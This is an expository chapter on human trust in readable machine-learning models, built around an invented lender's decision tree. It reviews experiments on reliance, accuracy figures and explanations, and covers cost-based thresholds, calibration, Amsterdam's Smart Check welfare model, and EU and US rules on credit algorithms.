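Once the lender has chosen a tree, its loan officers must decide when to follow it. They can read its three questions, and they know it was right on 87% of the 200 test loans. Either fact might make them trust the tree more, but the lender gains only if they also make better decisions.

Experiments on readable models and accuracy figures measure how much people say they trust a model, how much they rely on it, and whether they can tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. A result for one of these outcomes may not hold for the others.

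### More reliance and better-placed reliance

Let A be a model's accuracy, r the share of its correct predictions that an officer follows, and w the share of its wrong predictions that she follows. With only two possible outcomes, overruling a wrong prediction always gives the right answer, so her own accuracy is

Ar + (1 − A)(1 − w)

Suppose an officer follows the invented lender's tree on 70% of loans, and is equally likely to follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Her decisions are correct 65% of the time. If an attractive display leads her to follow it on 90% of loans, still equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, her accuracy rises to 80%. She gains 15 points because the tree is usually right, although she is no better at spotting its errors. If the tree were usually wrong, the same display would make her decisions worse.

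Her reliance is better placed only if the gap between r and w grows. An officer who follows 95% of the tree's correct predictions and half of its wrong ones is right 89% of the time, which beats the tree. Beating the tree is hard because she has to overrule more wrong predictions than correct ones, and the tree made only 26 wrong predictions in the test, compared with 174 correct ones. She therefore has to be nearly seven times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a correct one.

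### Apartment prices with visible and hidden weights

Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of readability in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a weight and adds up the results. Some participants had a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. In each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the predictions. The two models predicted the same price for almost all the apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers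 presented the models.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The rest practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average results for the ten new apartments with ordinary layouts, which sold for about $1.2 million on average:

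| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

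People who saw two weights were by far the best at guessing the model's predictions, while people who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. Seeing the weights therefore made the model's predictions easier to guess only when there were few of them.

Simulating the model better did not lead people to follow it more. The researchers had expected participants who saw a model with two visible weights to stay closer to its predictions than participants who saw the eight-fact black box. Instead, they were about $4,000 further away, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly $12,000, or 1% of the average price, so the experiment is good evidence that any effect on reliance was small.

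Readability made no apparent difference to what participants did, but it increased the trust they reported. On a five-point scale, participants who saw the model with two visible weights were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions than those who saw the eight-fact black box. This increase was small and did not reappear clearly in the second experiment.

All the groups with a model did better than the group without one, but they relied on the model too little on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

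### Spotting the model's mistakes

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could recognise a bad prediction. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which works well enough for ordinary apartments but greatly overprices small ones with many bathrooms. One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The researchers had invented it, so it had no true price, but they were confident the model's prediction was far too high.

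Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than participants with a black box, although the researchers had expected them to correct this mistake better. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real and had a known price. People who saw the weights also made larger errors on this apartment than people who didn't, and the group with no model made the smallest errors.

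Few participants may have known what apartments cost in New York, so in the second experiment Goldstein and colleagues divided the prices by ten to bring them close to the American median and repeated the study with 750 new people. The results were much the same, including the harm to error detection on the three-bathroom apartment.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a better measure of reliance. Someone whose estimate is close to the model's may have followed it or may have thought of a similar price independently. To separate these, the researchers asked for an estimate before and after participants saw the prediction. If u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the second and m the model's prediction, then

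weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

A person who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way, giving the advice a weight of 0.25. Showing people the model's weights again had no significant effect on how far they moved towards its predictions for ordinary apartments, and neither did calling it a "human expert" instead of a model. But this time there was no sign that visible weights harmed error detection, as people who saw them corrected the inflated prices about as well as people with a black box.

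The researchers had two explanations for the change. The first was that a screen full of weights may have distracted participants from the odd layout in the first two experiments. In the third, participants had already looked closely at each apartment, because they estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model. The second explanation was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. Participants in the first two experiments gave their estimates with their own guess of the model's prediction in front of them. Those who saw the weights could guess the model's inflated price more accurately, which may have raised their own estimates.

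In the fourth experiment, 800 people used only the two-fact model and did not guess its predictions, so there was no guess to anchor on. Half of them saw a message warning that certain apartments had unusual layouts. For the 726-square-foot apartment, their average estimates were as follows:

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

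The harm from visible weights reappeared only when participants got no warning. Distraction can explain this, but anchoring on a guess can't, because nobody had made one. Distraction is still an inference, because the researchers did not record where participants looked or what they were thinking. The warning also helped people who used the black box, so a lender could flag unusual applicants whether or not its model was readable, provided it could recognise them.

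These results are compatible with the story of the asthma rule, where reading a model exposed a dangerous fault, because the fault in the apartment model was also easy to find for someone looking for it. Goldstein and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing from the weights that the model put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms. The participants had the same weights on their screens but mostly missed the problem because they were busy pricing one apartment after another. The pneumonia researchers, like Goldstein and colleagues, examined the model before anybody used it, while a loan officer with 30 applications to process is more like the participants.

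None of the four experiments used a decision tree. A small tree shows less information than a list of eight weights, and Friedler and colleagues found that people can work out a tree's predictions more reliably than a regression's. Trees might therefore distract people less. But the model with only two weights also made people worse at catching errors, so a short model is not necessarily safe. The participants were also members of the public paid a few dollars to price apartments, and an experienced loan officer might be quicker to notice an odd applicant.

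### Choosing whether to use a readable model

In the apartment experiments, everyone who had a model saw its predictions. In practice, an officer may be able to ignore a model, and readability might matter more when the officer decides whether to use it. Many people avoid algorithms that predict better than they do, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions slightly, but their participants knew nothing about how the model worked.

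Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the study with a readable model. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, and earned more for accurate predictions. The model was a GAM, so the researchers could show half the participants a plot of how each input affected demand. All participants knew that the model was off by 80 bikes on average, when average demand was 190.

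Of the 280, only 180 had a choice about using the model. Some of these had to accept its predictions exactly as they were, and others could change each one by up to 50 bikes. (The remaining 100 saw every prediction and could change it freely, so the researchers didn't ask them to choose.) Here is how many chose the model:

| Comparison | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Could adjust predictions | 65 of 88 (74%) |
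| Could not adjust predictions | 47 of 92 (51%) |
| Saw the plots | 62 of 97 (64%) |
| Did not see the plots | 50 of 83 (60%) |

Being able to adjust predictions made a clear difference, but the plots had no significant effect. This is weaker evidence than the apartment experiments provide. An approximate 95% interval for the effect of the plots runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 18. The study therefore rules out a very large effect, but the plots could still have an effect big enough to matter to a lender.

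People who saw the plots also made slightly better predictions, with an average error of 109 bikes compared with 116, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed almost 1,300 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Participants saw the plots only once, before the task began, and the researchers suggest they may have glanced at them without studying them, though the study didn't measure attention. An officer who consulted the same tree every day would have far more opportunity to learn it.

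People who can change a model's predictions don't always improve them, either. Participants who could change predictions freely had an average error of 100 bikes, compared with about 80 for the model itself. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of these had been able to see its predictions. A minority apparently improved on the model by adjusting its predictions, but most would have done better to use them unchanged.

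### Ninety studies of explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) searched more widely and found a more favourable result for stated trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, they combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust.

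The results behind that average vary widely, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figure for how much the true correlation varies implies that a new study could plausibly find anything from almost no relationship to a correlation of nearly 0.4. The kind of explanation, the task and the users presumably matter, but an overall average can't show which of them a lender should worry about. Twenty of the studies used decision trees, but the paper gives no separate correlation for those studies.

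Sixty of the studies used surveys and questionnaires, which record attitudes. The paper says it excluded qualitative studies because they lacked the necessary statistics, yet it describes the other 30 as using qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. It is unclear how those 30 could have supplied correlations. Even if the overall figure is right, it mostly concerns what people said about their trust, and the apartment experiments show that people can report more confidence without relying more on a model.

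A larger correlation would not necessarily be a better result. Atf and Lewis cite the argument of Rudin and her colleagues that readable models may create distrust, because their purpose is to let users judge whether a model deserves trust. If reading a model raised people's trust in every good model and lowered it by the same amount in every bad one, a collection of studies covering equal numbers of each would show an average effect of zero, even though trust had moved in the right direction every time. To detect this, researchers have to vary the model's quality as well as its readability and check whether people trust the better models more.

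### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

An accuracy figure is a more direct sign of quality, and people respond to it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments in which members of the public predicted whether people at real speed dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own.

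In the first experiment, with 1,994 participants, the researchers told some people that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and told others nothing. These figures were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies and chosen 40 cases on which all four made the same predictions. After 20 cases, every participant saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

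The researchers measured reliance in two ways. Agreement is the share of a person's final predictions that match the model's, which includes cases where the person had the same idea from the start. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed sides, which is closer to real influence. At the end, they also asked participants how much they had trusted the model in each half. This is how much of the variation between people the stated accuracy accounted for:

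| Measure | Before seeing the model's score | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

People followed a model more often when they were told it was 90% or 95% accurate than when they were told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. After they had seen the model at work, the stated accuracy still had an effect, but a much smaller one. All three measures changed together, unlike in the apartment study. Paying some participants an extra ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, though ten cents is a far smaller stake than a defaulted loan.

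The other two experiments varied how accurate the model was in the first 20 cases people saw. In the first, when the model got only 55% of those cases right, it no longer made a detectable difference whether the researchers had described it as 60% or 90% accurate, but the description still mattered when the model got them all right. In the final experiment, with 1,042 participants, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. All participants then saw identical predictions for the remaining 20 cases. People who had seen the model do better followed these predictions more often, whatever the stated accuracy.

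It is reasonable to learn from experience, especially if the earlier test data might differ from present cases. But 20 cases are very few. If a model gets 16 of 20 right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 58% to 92%, which includes 90%. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 cases. If those cases resembled the new ones, a person who knew this and had been told the model was 90% accurate should have combined 450 correct predictions out of 500 with 16 out of 20 and arrived at 89.6%, almost the same as before the disappointing score.

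Participants generally followed the model more after seeing its score, even when they had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues suspected that people compare the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so nearly all of them had just learned that it was better than they were. The data mostly fitted this explanation, except when the model scored far below its stated accuracy. Loan officers can seldom make this comparison, because they wait years to learn how their own decisions turned out.

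Nearly all the participants would have done better by following the model every time, so a high accuracy figure that made them follow it more was useful. But the figure could not help them decide which predictions to reject. An officer who knows that the invented lender's tree is right about 87% of loans has reason to follow it in general, but she needs information about the individual case to judge whether a prediction is among the 13% that are wrong.

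### Confidence in a single prediction

Many models can provide some information of this kind by giving each prediction a confidence score, which estimates how likely the prediction is to be correct. The error rates in the leaves of the lender's tree could serve the same purpose.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added confidence scores to the speed dating task. They varied the model's confidence, its stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed, in eight combinations. After each case, participants also estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be correct.

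Higher model confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed the model or how much they said they trusted it. Stated and observed accuracy affected all three. Once people had seen the observed accuracy, it generally had the largest effect on reliance and reported trust. Rechkemmer and Yin describe relying so heavily on a few observed cases as potentially irrational.

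Case-by-case information may still be useful. Rechkemmer and Yin compared models with different levels of confidence, but an officer's best use of confidence scores is to compare applicants under the same model, so a weak effect between models may not be a bad sign. Rechkemmer and Yin also cite an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people trusted a model more when it was more confident. However, confidence scores can be wrong, and those from a tree's own training data are usually too high.

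### Accuracy and explanations together

The evidence so far on accuracy and readability comes from separate experiments, so their effects are hard to compare. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both a system's accuracy and the quality of its explanations in one study. Participants had to identify offensive tweets for a company whose social media pages were aimed at teenagers.

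The researchers built three systems, which classified 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets correctly. They made the last one by training a good neural network on reversed labels. Some participants saw faithful explanations, which highlighted the four words in a tweet that had most influenced the system. Others saw nonsensical explanations, which highlighted four random words, and the rest saw no highlighting. Combining the three systems with these three conditions gave nine groups, with usable data from 286 participants, or about 32 per group.

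Participants first labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing the system's verdicts. Papenmeier and colleagues counted switching from a correct answer to match a wrong verdict as trust, and switching to the correct answer although the system disagreed as mistrust. They also gave participants a 19-item questionnaire about trust.

Accuracy had the largest effect on trust. Both nonsensical and faithful explanations reduced trust in the system with 97% accuracy, but only nonsensical ones reduced trust in the system with 76% accuracy. Faithful explanations did not persuade people to trust the system that was almost always wrong. People's behavior also differed from what they reported, as in the apartment study.

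The result for the worst system is encouraging, because trust followed quality and good explanations did not interfere. But participants had just judged the tweets themselves, so they hardly needed an accuracy figure or an explanation to notice that the system was calling harmless tweets offensive. A loan officer cannot check a system's predictions this way, because he cannot tell by looking at an applicant whether the applicant will default.

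The drop in trust for the best system is harder to interpret. If faithful explanations reduced trust in a system that was right 97% of the time, they made users' trust match its accuracy less well. Papenmeier and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that revealing a system's limits may cancel out the benefits of openness. The measure of behaviour is also weak here, because each participant had at most about one chance in 15 tweets to follow a wrong prediction from such an accurate system. The highlighted words only partly explain how a neural network reached its prediction. Someone who read a whole tree would have a complete explanation, and might react differently.

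The random highlighting also carried some information, because tweets are short. When the researchers gave the systems only the four random words, the systems classified the tweet as they had classified the full text about three times out of four. With the four words chosen to be faithful, they did so at least 97% of the time. The study therefore compared good explanations with poor ones more than with meaningless ones.

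### A discriminatory rule behind a persuasive display

Participants in the tweet study distrusted explanations that looked wrong. Explanations that are correct but irrelevant may be more dangerous. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with an untrustworthy model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. Its only rule was that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

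On records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, this rule was 93.7% accurate, while predicting that everybody would pass was 94.8% accurate. The two differ only for Black men, whom the rule predicted would fail, so the rule's lower accuracy means that most of these men passed.

The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's predictions in view. They saw one of three displays:

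- The simplest display gave the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the information that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it.
- The accuracy display added the 93.7% figure and other statistics about the model's performance, but not the baseline.
- The fullest display also added charts of how the candidate compared with others on grades and similar facts, and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results.

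Everything on the screen was true, but none of it revealed that the model predicted every Black man would fail the exam. The charts suggested that the model used grades, although it did not. The profiles of similar candidates gave those people's actual exam results but not what the model would have predicted for them, which helped to conceal the rule.

Participants with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong. On a trust scale, they gave the model an average of 25.3, compared with 16.8 from participants with the simplest display and 20.1 from those with the accuracy display. The average for the accuracy display was not significantly different from either of the others.

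The accuracy figures alone therefore did not significantly raise trust ratings. This is compatible with the results of Yin and colleagues, who compared high accuracy figures with low ones among nearly 2,000 people. Correll and colleagues had fewer than 30 people in each group, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the speed dating study. Their display also combined several statistics, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the 93.7% figure.

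The extra information also affected how people judged the model's fairness. Twelve of the 28 participants who saw the simplest display mentioned problems with race or gender in their written comments, and fewer did in the other two groups. Participants rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 out of 7 with the simplest display and 4.8 with each of the others. Their ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between displays. No participant in any group worked out the rule completely, and several explained the predictions with facts the model didn't use.

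The warning applies to the information a lender shows alongside a model's prediction. Even detailed and accurate information can make officers rely more on the prediction without giving them a better reason to. For example, an officer who sees charts of an applicant's income and debts may assume that the prediction took them into account, even if the model's path for that applicant uses only missed payments.

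The study is not evidence against readable models, because participants never saw the rule. Written as a tree, the rule would have had two questions, one about race and one about gender, and few people would probably have read it and still called the model fair. But Correll and colleagues did not test this, because they had no group that saw the rule. The researchers in the apartment study had also expected a visible fault to put people on their guard, and it did not, even though participants could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom.

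## Deciding whether a model is good enough to deploy

Loan officers are likely to miss many of a model's mistakes, even when they can read the model. The lender therefore has to decide before deployment whether it can accept those mistakes. That depends on what each kind of error costs and what the lender would do without the model, so an accuracy of 87% isn't enough to decide it.

### The cost of each error

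Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a default the tree fails to predict costs the lender $3,000, and that refusing a borrower who would have repaid costs $500 in lost profit. These are the results of three policies on the 200 test loans:

| Policy | Accuracy | Missed defaults | Good loans refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 80% | 40 | 0 | $120,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 20% | 0 | 160 | $80,000 |
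| Follow the tree | 87% | 18 | 8 | $58,000 |

Lending to everyone is right four times as often as refusing everyone, but it costs 50% more because each missed default costs as much as six wrong refusals.

How much money the tree saves depends on how well the officers screen borrowers without it. The officers had approved all 200 test borrowers, and the lender made $80,000 on the good loans and lost $120,000 on the bad ones, for a net loss of $40,000. If the officers had used the tree as a second check, they would have turned away 30 of those borrowers and the lender would have made $22,000. A lender whose officers already turned away the same 30 would gain nothing from an equally accurate tree.

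Costs also matter when comparing the tree with the black box that a company offered the lender. The black box was right about 178 loans, four more than the tree, but its errors could still have cost more than the tree's. Given the loans on which the two models disagreed, those 22 errors could have cost between $31,000 and $66,000, depending on how many were missed defaults.

### Choosing a threshold

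If an applicant's chance of default is p, lending to him costs 3,000p on average and refusing him costs 500(1 − p). Refusal is cheaper when

3,000p > 500(1 − p), or p > 500/3,500 ≈ 14%

The lender should therefore refuse anyone whose chance of default is above about 14%. The original tree predicts the more common outcome in each leaf, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. That threshold would be right only if both errors cost the same.

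In the leaf for borrowers with a missed payment, low debt and an older job, four of the 20 test borrowers defaulted. The tree predicts repayment, but a 20% default rate is above the threshold. Lending to all 20 costs $12,000 and refusing them costs $8,000, so the leaf should predict default. Every borrower with a missed payment then gets the same prediction, and the tree shrinks to one question, whether the borrower missed a payment in the last year. Its accuracy falls from 87% to 81%, barely above the baseline, but its cost falls from $58,000 to $54,000.

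Most of the remaining cost comes from the 14 defaulters with clean payment records, so a question that picked out some of them would be valuable. In the training data, the invented question about overdrafts, which pruning would remove, picks out 20 borrowers with clean payment records, seven of whom defaulted. With a threshold of 14%, the lender should refuse all 20, which would save $14,500 on the training loans. Analysts who know the costs should use them when growing the tree as well as when setting the threshold.

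The change to the older-job leaf rests on very little evidence. With four defaults in 20 loans, the 95% interval for the default rate runs from about 8% to 42%, which includes the threshold. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 20 would contain four or more defaults about 13% of the time. At that rate, refusing these borrowers would cost the lender an extra $150 each on average. If two of the four defaulters had repaid, the change would have raised the cost on the test loans by $3,000 instead of lowering it by $4,000.

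The $54,000 figure is also too optimistic, because the analysts chose the change after seeing the test results instead of using validation data. They now need new loans to estimate what the one-question tree will cost.

The costs are debatable. If a default cost less than $2,000, the leaf should go back to predicting repayment. The $500 covers only the lender's lost profit, not the harm to the refused borrower. The one-question tree refuses 24 good borrowers, compared with eight for the original. If the lender counted another $500 for the harm to each good borrower refused, the threshold for refusing a loan would rise to 25% and the lender would lend to this group again.

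Hospitals face a similar choice with sepsis alerts. At the University of Michigan, 12% of the stays that Epic's first model flagged involved sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for each true one. Those alerts would be worthwhile only if failing to warn about a case was more than seven times as bad as a false alarm and doctors learned something new from them.

### Calibration

A threshold of 14% is useful only if the model's probabilities are about right. A model is calibrated if about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% chance of default do default, and likewise for every other probability. Analysts check this by grouping cases by predicted risk, as a tree's leaves already do, and comparing each group's average prediction with its actual default rate.

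Accuracy and AUC can both miss poor calibration. If a black box estimated every borrower's risk at half its true value, it would rank borrowers in the same order as the true risks and have the same AUC. But it would give a 10% risk to borrowers who default 20% of the time, so the lender would accept them and lose an average of $200 on each compared with refusing them. Analysts can often correct this by replacing each score with the default rate observed at that score in validation data.

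Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that gave every borrower the overall default rate of 20% would be calibrated, but its predictions wouldn't separate risky borrowers from safe ones. At these costs, the lender would refuse everyone.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose a way to combine a performance figure with evidence about calibration and the sizes of the dataset and test sample. In their experiments, single figures tended to overestimate how well models performed. They recommend looking at the probable range of performance. For the lender, this would mean working out the cost at both ends of each leaf's interval.

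For borrowers with a clean record, that interval runs from 6% to 15%, so even here the test doesn't quite establish that lending is worthwhile. The training data offer some reassurance, since 56 of 600 such borrowers defaulted, which gives an interval of 7% to 12%. Training rates can be too favourable, but probably not by much here, because the group is large and defined by a single question.

### Results for subgroups

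An average can also hide poor results for a small group of borrowers. Suppose the invented test results looked like this by age:

| Age | Borrowers | Accuracy | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 20 | 60% | 5 of 15 |
| 25 and over | 180 | 90% | 3 of 145 |
| All | 200 | 87% | 8 of 160 |

The tree rejects a third of the borrowers under 25 who would have repaid, compared with 2% of the older ones. The overall figure hardly reflects this because only a tenth of the borrowers are under 25. An officer could not have learned the size of this gap from the tree, which doesn't use age.

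With so few young borrowers, the 60% estimate has an interval of 39% to 78%. Analysts who want a better one need more test loans from that group. They should also decide beforehand which groups to check. If they compare 20 groups, one will probably fall outside its 95% interval by chance.

### Combining reading and testing

Either reading or testing can be enough to reject a model. If an officer finds a question about reminder letters in the tree, the lender should not deploy the tree, however well it scored. The lender should also reject the tree if its errors cost more than current practice, even if every question makes sense. A good result on one check doesn't make up for a bad result on the other, so the lender shouldn't average the two results into a single score.

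The evidence in a model's favour is more limited. A good test score is evidence of how often the model will be right on similar cases, within the margin of error. Reading the rules and finding nothing wrong is evidence that the model has none of the faults the reader knew to look for. It also makes the test score more believable, because it rules out some of the bad reasons a model might score well.

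Herd and Burton note that safety engineers typically combine different kinds of evidence. This helps the lender more than repeating one kind would, because a second test on the same records would repeat any fault in them, whereas an officer who knows how clerks update employment details might notice it. With a black box, the lender loses this check and has to rely more on lists of inputs, stress tests and data from elsewhere.

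Reading a model and testing it can also lead to different conclusions, as they did with the asthma rule. A rule that surprises one of the lender's officers may be a fault, or it may reflect something she didn't know about borrowers. The officers should investigate it as the pneumonia researchers did, by asking people who know how the lender treated the borrowers it covers.

### Silent trials, pilots and monitoring

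Old records can't show whether the tree will work in the lender's daily business. In a silent trial, the tree makes predictions but officers decide without seeing them, so its mistakes don't harm applicants. The trial can expose leaks, and it soon shows how many applicants reach each leaf and how often the tree would have contradicted the officers.

A silent trial can't show what officers will do with the predictions. To find out, the lender needs a pilot that compares the tree with current practice. The lender could randomly assign each application to officers who use the tree or to officers who don't, and compare the average profit per application. Refused applications count as zero profit in both groups, so the lender can tell which way of working is more profitable without knowing whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

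However, the pilot has to be large because profit varies widely between applications. On the test loans, profit per application under the tree had a standard deviation of about $1,000. If using the tree raised average profit by $100 per application, the lender would need about 1,600 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and would then have to wait for the loans to be repaid or default.

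After deployment, the lender should keep comparing default rates in each leaf with the threshold. It should also decide in advance what result would make it stop using the tree. But it can monitor only the groups it lends to, so once it refuses everybody with a missed payment, it will never learn whether the 20% default rate in the older-job leaf was due to chance. Lending to 100 such applicants as an experiment would cost about $20,000 more than refusing them if the rate really is 20%, and the interval for the default rate would still run from 13% to 29%.

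### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took many of these steps with a readable model and still had to withdraw it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers were already picking out suspicious applications for investigators, who could demand bank records or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year.

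Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of GAM, that the city trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city had considered using age until a council of welfare recipients and advocates objected. The council later opposed the whole project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

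Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which the Pulitzer Center says organisations rarely do before deploying a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

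Which group the model treated worse depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but non-Dutch applicants who had made no mistake were much more likely to be flagged. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

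It could not have equalised every measure. In any group, let s be the share flagged, d the share of flags that are wrong, b the share of applications that deserve investigation, and f the share of sound applications wrongly flagged. Then

f(1 − b) = sd

because both sides equal the share of the group wrongly flagged. If two groups have the same s and d but different values of b, their values of f must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Lighthouse Reports goes further and claims that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The equation doesn't imply that, since a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

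The city retrained the model after changing how much each past case counted. For example, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities whose applications had deserved investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

From June to August 2023, the city used the new version on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem hardly differed from the caseworkers' record. The city had said in the Dutch Algorithm Register that it would use the pilot to determine whether the new method was better for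 residents, and it shelved the model in November 2023.

Poor calibration probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If the training share was half, the true share in use was 7%, and the two kinds of applicant otherwise looked the same as in training, the odds at that score should be

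(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

This corresponds to a probability of about 9%, not 56%. As with the lender's threshold, flagging people at 9% makes sense only if missing a faulty application is about ten times as bad as investigating a sound one, but the city had wanted to reduce needless investigations. The calculation is rough because nobody knows the true share of faulty applications, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it.

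The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports gives the differences between groups without margins of error, so chance may account for part of them. In the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. If the city had randomly assigned applications to the model or the caseworkers, it could have separated the effect of the model from changes in who was applying.

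Because Smart Check was readable, outsiders could question its inputs, and journalists could work out how it would score an imaginary applicant. But nationality and gender were not among those inputs, so nobody could have read the size or direction of the bias from the model. The city found the bias by checking outcomes, and found the reversal only by checking them again in live use.

### What the law requires

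The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used to assess credit, according to the National Law Review. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could affect its accuracy. They must also give its performance for specific groups when appropriate and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain its output.

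*Article 15* of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy that stays consistent throughout the system's life, but doesn't set a minimum. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, ties the level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. An accuracy of 87% could therefore be appropriate for one use but not another, and the lender has to decide whether it is appropriate for its own use and defend that decision.

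These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin for credit assessment in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

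In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific main reasons for the decision. Telling an applicant that his score was too low is not enough. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022).

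The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same duty, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. This did not remove the duty, which comes from the act and the regulation. According to a summary of the withdrawal notice (2025), the bureau was generally withdrawing guidance because its policy was not to issue any, and it didn't dispute what the documents said.

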